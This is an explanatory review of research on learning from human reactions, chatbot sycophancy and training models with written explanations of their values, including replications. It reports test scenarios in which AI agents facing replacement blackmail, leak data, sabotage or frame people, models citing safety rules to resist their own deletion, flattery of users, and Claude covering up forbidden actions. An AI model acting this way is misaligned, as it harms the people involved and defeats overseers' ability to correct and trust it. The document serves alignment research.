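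In an early attempt to learn from facial reactions, Cui and colleagues (2020) showed seventeen people a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid the participants according to the taxi's score, so that they would want it to do well, but didn't ask them to teach it. The six researchers first tried to rank the three events from the participants' faces. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin.

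Their neural network also did significantly better than chance. In live sessions with ten new people, it favoured a reward function that would lead to the best behaviour by the end of seven sessions. The researchers then used it to rank eight recordings of a robot sorting rubbish, based on the combined reactions of a group of viewers. Its ranking scored 0.70 against the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. The conditions were favourable because the viewers had nothing else to react to. Cui and colleagues also note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

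Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers as they read chatbots' answers, and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. When the workers compared two answers, models that used only the text predicted their choice about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. A model that used their reading behaviour was right 64% of the time. The mouse data was more useful than the eye data, partly because people have to scroll through long answers. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a prediction that is right 64% of the time provides about 0.06 bits of information about the choice, whereas a click can provide a whole bit. But mouse data can be collected from far more readers, because they all move the mouse and hardly any click on a thumb.

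Brain signals can be more accurate. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a 64-electrode cap to record electrical activity in the brains of ten people. Each person read 130 descriptions, saw a computer-generated image of each, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best model predicted the answer with 80.68% accuracy from the two seconds of brain activity just before the press. This is about 0.29 bits of information per image. The researchers asked for every rating twice and dropped the images on which people changed their minds, so accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary use.

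Zhang and colleagues then used the predictions to improve images. Whenever the system predicted that a person was dissatisfied, a language model rewrote the description and the image generator tried again. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92%. The researchers compared the results only with the first image. Revising every image, without any brain signal, might also have improved the results. The brain signal showed only whether to try again. The language model could infer what to change from the written description, which might ask for seven ice cubes and three coins.

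Zhang and colleagues designed their system with people who can't speak or move in mind, for whom even a yes-or-no signal could be valuable. The system is less likely to solve the problem of flattery, because the model learned to predict whether people would press "satisfied". A perfect version would reproduce those ratings without anyone pressing a button. If a flattering answer pleases someone enough to earn a thumbs-up, a brain scan will probably show that they're pleased too.

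A brain signal may not measure the person's own opinion. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) used light to measure blood flow in the brain and trained its models on labels for how well a robot was performing. The study acknowledges that these labels may not match what the participants thought.

Unlike a single rating, continuous reactions can show which part of an answer someone reacted to. If a user frowned at the third sentence, the system could link the frown to that sentence, but it couldn't determine from the frown whether the sentence was wrong or only unwelcome.

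### Written standards and expert testers

OpenAI's Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. It didn't prevent the April release because none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release checked for sycophancy. The company gave users' ratings more influence over the decision than it gave the Model Spec.

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B tests looked good and the evidence was only testers' impressions. Some users would be able to try new versions early and comment on them. OpenAI also planned to change its training to steer models away from sycophancy and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. (Developers can also train a model directly on written principles.)

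Written standards and expert testers help in different ways. A standard names the fault, so testers can check for it separately from whether people liked the answer. The testers in April noticed a problem that OpenAI had no measure for, though they could describe their unease in hardly more detail than a thumbs-down gives. But they had spent a long time with the Model Spec and were judging the model's behaviour in general, while a user was judging one answer to their own question.

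A standard can also make distinctions that a rating can't. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives ten rules for judging conversations. In its example, a manager talking to a chatbot is sure that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The chatbot shouldn't change its view just because the manager insists, but it should if the manager produces a message in which the colleague admits it. Either way, it should acknowledge the manager's frustration. A manager who wanted support might click thumbs-up whenever the chatbot agreed, with or without the evidence.

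### Whether chatbots flatter people less now

Evidence from 2026 doesn't show a clear decline in sycophancy. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat. In one version of the test, newer models from five of six families were less likely to agree when the user added "right?" to a statement such as "Luna is the better choice". But when users said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Newer models may have learned to resist one way of asking for approval without becoming more independent in general.

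*The Granularity Gap* (2026) found no steady improvement in Google's Gemini models either. Their average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in the 2.0 generation to 1.83 in the 2.5 generation, then fell to 1.48 in the next. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 54 models from eight companies, and every one gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. They found no significant trend among models released since 2024.

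Studies disagree about how much flattery people want. In March 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, and that people trusted and preferred chatbots that took their side. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side 51% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

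Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot with one they had instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the second slightly less useful and enjoyable. Both results could be right if people like some flattery but not too much. Training on approval would then produce a moderately flattering chatbot rather than an ever more flattering one.

The measured effects on people also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. In the *Science* study, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a relationship than a conversation with a chatbot that didn't flatter them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, in an experiment with 1,500 people. On average, the chatbot moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings, probably because it also told them things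 they hadn't considered. The more sycophantic version shifted decisions this way less.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement over five messages. The models tended to give in, but when the researchers instructed them to put accuracy first, they held their position and their replies became cold and dismissive. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy and favoured ones in which another model had already failed, so the results don't show how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use.

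## Language models given the same examples and different explanations

OpenAI's written standard discouraged flattery, but the company didn't test the April 2025 update against it. Developers can also use a standard in training, by giving a model text that explains how it should behave and why. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two studies of what explanations add to examples of good behaviour. Both deal with a form of reward ambiguity in which several motives can fit the same examples.

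### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Someone who prefers cream cheese to Brie may like things that are cheap and easy to find, may like American things, or may just like cream cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations could determine which of these motives a language model learns.

They started with two copies of the base model of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The training then had two stages:

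1. **Midtraining.** Each copy went on learning to predict text, but now from computer-generated documents about how an AI model should behave. For one copy, the documents explained a set of cheese preferences by the value of affordability. For the other, they explained the same preferences by pro-American values.
2. **Fine-tuning.** Both copies then learned from the same example conversations, in which an assistant expressed those cheese preferences.

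The researchers tested both models on topics they had kept out of training. The model trained on documents about affordability consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both models were trained on the same examples, so this difference came from the documents.

But the documents might have had this effect without the examples, since a model trained on many texts about the merits of affordable things may come to favour them anyway. Li and colleagues therefore also trained models on the documents and on ordinary conversations that didn't mention cheese. These models applied the values to new subjects less than models trained on both the documents and the cheese examples. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents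 also had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, as it wasn't enough for the two to appear together in the training data.

### An agent that finds out it may be replaced

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent and reads messages showing that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Researchers call such behaviour agentic misalignment.

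The documents for this experiment discussed why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a short exchange of one question and one answer. The test was very different, because the model had to use tools, notice the opportunity on its own and, if it behaved well, accept being replaced.

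The main comparison was with a method based on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason in writing about its safety rules before it answers. The model first imitates examples that contain such reasoning, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers. Li and colleagues copied only the first stage. Their version learned from examples with written reasoning but never read the documents.

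| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues write that neither documents nor examples alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. That is clearly true of Qwen2.5, but in Qwen3, examples with reasoning removed most of the harmful actions even without the documents.

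Those examples also contained explanations, so the table doesn't compare a model given reasons with one given none. With this amount of data, both models did better when given documents explaining the principles, followed by examples without reasoning, than when given examples with reasoning.

The researchers then varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens (words or parts of words). With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer examples without reasoning, or 10 times fewer with it. These figures don't count the documents.

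With the most data, however, examples with reasoning caught up on Qwen3. Both methods brought harmful actions close to zero, so the test could no longer show which was better. For that model, the documents may have taught more efficiently what enough examples with reasoning could also teach. This fits LaCroix's weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for alignment, better than the claim that language is necessary. The result doesn't show that examples of actions alone would have caught up, because these examples included written reasoning.

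### Rules with reasons and rules with more rules

Explanations could also help by making rules harder to misread. Li and colleagues wrote three standards that shared five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third divided the rules into many detailed subrules. The second and third were the same length, and they used equal amounts of training data for all three.

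Adding either subrules or explanations to the rules reduced harmful behaviour. The two additions differed more in how often models misused a rule to justify doing harm. For example, The Decoder describes models that treated their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a safety rule was meant to prevent. In Qwen2.5, such misuse fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations.

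Badea and Artus recommended showing machines what to do instead of telling them, but in this experiment explaining more in words helped. A model that has read why a rule exists can check its interpretation of the rule against that reason, although the explanation is also in words, so the model could misread it too.

### Refusals with and without ethical reasoning

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested Sonnet 4 on fictional situations in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

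The researchers first trained the model on good behaviour in very similar situations. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. Training on these reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

For the next version, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses. The best set told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the model being trained saw only the situation and the response. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The results were similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 conversations, so the improvement didn't come from having more examples.

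The assistant refused to misbehave in both sets of conversations, but it wrote about the decision differently in each. In one conversation from the first set, an AI that assesses boat repairs is competing with another system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging it. The AI considers at length what will happen if the other system wins, then rejects sabotage in a couple of sentences. In a conversation from the second set, an AI could falsify performance data. It discusses its duty to be honest, says the measure is unfair and plans to object through proper channels.

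The first response also gives a reason, so the experiment doesn't compare unexplained actions with explained ones. The extra instructions also asked for honesty, openness and deference, which could have changed the assistant's attitude as well as its explanations. But both sets of examples showed the right decision in nearly the same kind of situation, and one set worked far better, so a model trained on such examples learns from more than the decision.

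### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues found it even more efficient to train on conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to do more without human approval. The AI declines to choose a threshold, discusses an earlier accident and suggests automating only the steps that are easy to reverse.

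| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Refusals in test-like situations | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched the results of training on the largest set of test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. It also produced the best overall result on an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. The audit result matters more than the scores on the original tests, because training on situations that resemble a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like situations, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often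 than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

The model couldn't have learned to refuse blackmail by copying the advice conversations, since none of them showed an AI agent refusing anything. It must have learned something more general, such as a principle or an idea of Claude's character.

Not all ethical advice had this effect. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%. The unrewritten responses were also advice in words, which the model had written under instructions to follow the constitution.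 The reasons in the training data therefore have to be good ones, and a person or a model has to judge which reasons are good.

### Learning a character from documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large, carefully made collection reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The stories often described a character's thoughts and feelings, so they could show why the character acted as it did.

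It's less clear that the model learned from those reasons. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 had treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved the way AIs often do in fiction. In the sabotage test, it misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The new stories may have worked by changing how the model expected an AI to behave, which doesn't require the model to follow an argument. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories mattered.

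Models could also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The researchers found that models that remembered it better also tended to blackmail less, which is evidence against pure recitation. But the models, even Opus 4.5, gave somewhat different answers when asked "what do you think?" instead of "what does Claude think?"

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have had perfect scores on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 had chosen blackmail in up to 96% of cases. These scores are weak evidence that teaching reasons works, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on situations like the test, and later models may have read about the test itself. Kutasov and colleagues avoided the second problem by experimenting on models whose training on general text had finished before Anthropic published the test.

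### The examples were text too

Both studies compare text that shows what to do with text that also explains why, so neither compares wordless teaching with verbal teaching. The cheese examples were sentences such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie", and the refusals were written responses. A system that learned from clicks, movements or facial expressions might need explanations more than these models did, or might be unable to use them.

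The models had also learned many human concepts from text before either experiment began. To generalize from preferring cream cheese to preferring cheaper art, a model needs to know what cream cheese and paintings cost and what it means to value affordability. The documents only had to connect the cheese preferences to a concept the model already had. The network that learned to score Hopper's backflips had no such concepts, so documents about affordability would not have helped it. Similarly, language had its advantage for human teachers when they and their learners shared words for the relevant features.

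If affordability and pro-American values were the only two possibilities, one bit of information would be enough to choose between them. A person could supply it by picking a cheap imported cheese over an expensive American one. As with the coloured cubes, a truthful explanation could also rule out other motives, such as a liking for mild flavours. The cheese experiment shows that explanations can steer what a model learns from examples when the examples fit more than one value, but it doesn't show that an explanation was the only way to teach the right one.

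### Repeating the experiments

In September 2026, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published an approximate replication of the cheese experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents had changed what models learned from the cheese examples, or whether each had simply had its own effect. If T is how strongly a model expresses a value, the test is whether

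T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

Suppose T is the share of a model's answers that favour affordable things, and the model scores 0.50 with neither the examples nor the documents, 0.55 with only the examples and 0.65 with only the documents. If the two effects add up, the model will score 0.70 with both. If it scores 0.80, the extra 0.10 comes from combining them.

Of the twelve such results, from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were not statistically significant. Llama had the largest effect for pro-American values, 0.16, but no significant effect for affordability. Mistral's Nemo had the reverse, with 0.20 for affordability and no significant effect for pro-American values. In three models, the pro-American documents worked better without the cheese examples.

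Baines and colleagues conclude that the effects are small and inconsistent at this scale. They had to reconstruct some of the materials, and they trained each version only once, while Li and colleagues trained theirs four times. Still, the original result seems to depend a good deal on the model and the value.

The safety results held up better. When Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues had released, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 48% of the time after training on examples with reasoning, and 3% when it had also been trained on the documents. For Qwen3 the figures were 14% and 11%, a smaller gap than in the original study. Most of the evidence that the documents improve on examples with reasoning therefore comes from Qwen2.5.

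### When 2% of the examples disagree

Baines and colleagues also designed a test in which a model works as a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages. A fictional charter sets out which crews qualify and gives priority to those with the fewest voyages that year. It never mentions cost. A clerk who cares only about profit would choose the cheapest crew instead.

Some models read documents about clerks who follow the charter, and others read about clerks who maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. The researchers tested them on cases where the two favoured different crews. They then repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that supported the motive the model *hadn't* read about. The results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, were:

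| Documents | Choices that fit the documents, all examples ambiguous | Choices that fit the documents, 2% of examples opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

The documents determined what the model learned unless the examples contradicted them. When they did, 164 examples largely overrode training on 190 million tokens of documents.

A sensible learner could have understood the documents and still done this, because the documents act as a prior, and a few clear examples can outweigh even a strong prior. Profit explains all 8,192 examples in the charter model's training, while the charter explains only 8,028. Suppose the documents made a learner 1,000 to 1 confident that clerks follow the charter rather than maximise profit. Suppose also that, when the charter and profit conflict, a clerk who follows the charter picks the cheapest crew by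 mistake 1% of the time, while a clerk who maximises profit always picks it. After two examples of clerks picking the cheapest crew against the charter, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of profit.

A person who had read the charter might instead conclude that the 164 examples were errors. That would often be the better conclusion in practice, because people make mistakes when they write or rate training examples. With current methods, developers can't count on an explanation to correct for such mistakes.

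In conversation, the charter model endorsed the charter about equally often with and without the opposing examples, although the two versions made completely different choices. Anyone who inferred the model's aims from its statements would have been wrong about one of the versions.

Opposing examples weakened the effect of the email agent's training more gradually. When 2% of the examples went against the standard, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the same examples led to a rate of 65%, so the documents still gave substantial protection. With 20% opposing examples, the model given the documents returned to 67%, its rate before any of this training. Qwen3 didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the examples went against the standard.

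Li and colleagues had reported a flatter curve for Qwen2.5, which made the method look more robust. But that curve started at about 50% harmful actions with no opposing examples, while another part of their paper gave 5% for the same condition. Baines and colleagues' figures agree with the 5%.

### Principles that no example demonstrates

Explanations would be especially valuable if they could teach behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, because developers can't anticipate every situation. To test this, Baines and colleagues described all seven clauses of the charter in the documents but demonstrated only five in the examples. The documents raised GLM's success on the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and that of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, from 26% to 37%.

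Many of the documents contained worked cases, which are also a kind of demonstration. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with general descriptions, the benefit shrank. The descriptions alone taught the models something, but not reliably.

The results were worse in a test with an invented programming language called Python 4. The documents described its rules, and the training examples demonstrated four of them. The more the models trained on these examples, the less they used four other rules from the documents. In GLM, use of those other rules fell from about 75% to 50%. Perhaps the models learned from the examples that normal programs don't use those rules. Similarly, if an owner explained ten rules to a household robot but only demonstrated six, the robot could become less likely to follow the other four.

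The effect of explanations also depends on how a model learns from its examples. In a version of Gemma 4, documents about the charter increased charter-following choices by 34 percentage points when the model then imitated ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when it learned from the same cases by reinforcement learning without writing out its reasoning. A version that did write out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

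### Whether the effects last

An explanation given early in training may lose much of its effect during the large amount of reinforcement learning that companies usually do afterwards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment on this. OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents describing AIs that behave well, and another on documents describing AIs that behave badly. Both then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The models still differed on questions close to the documents, but they showed no consistent difference in more realistic conversations and agent tasks, where the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs sometimes did better.

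These documents were fictional scenarios, not explanations of a standard, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. The experiment therefore tests documents without matching examples, which Li and colleagues also found much less effective than using both together. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of documents about the constitution did last through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the models had learned from the documents.

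Reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvements. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and the gains persisted when testers put the model under pressure.

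Anthropic's researchers have become more cautious since May. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, who studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also wrote that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

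This is a general judgement, not a controlled comparison, so Claude might have behaved worse without the explanations. But Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, and they haven't been enough to make good behaviour carry over reliably from training to use.
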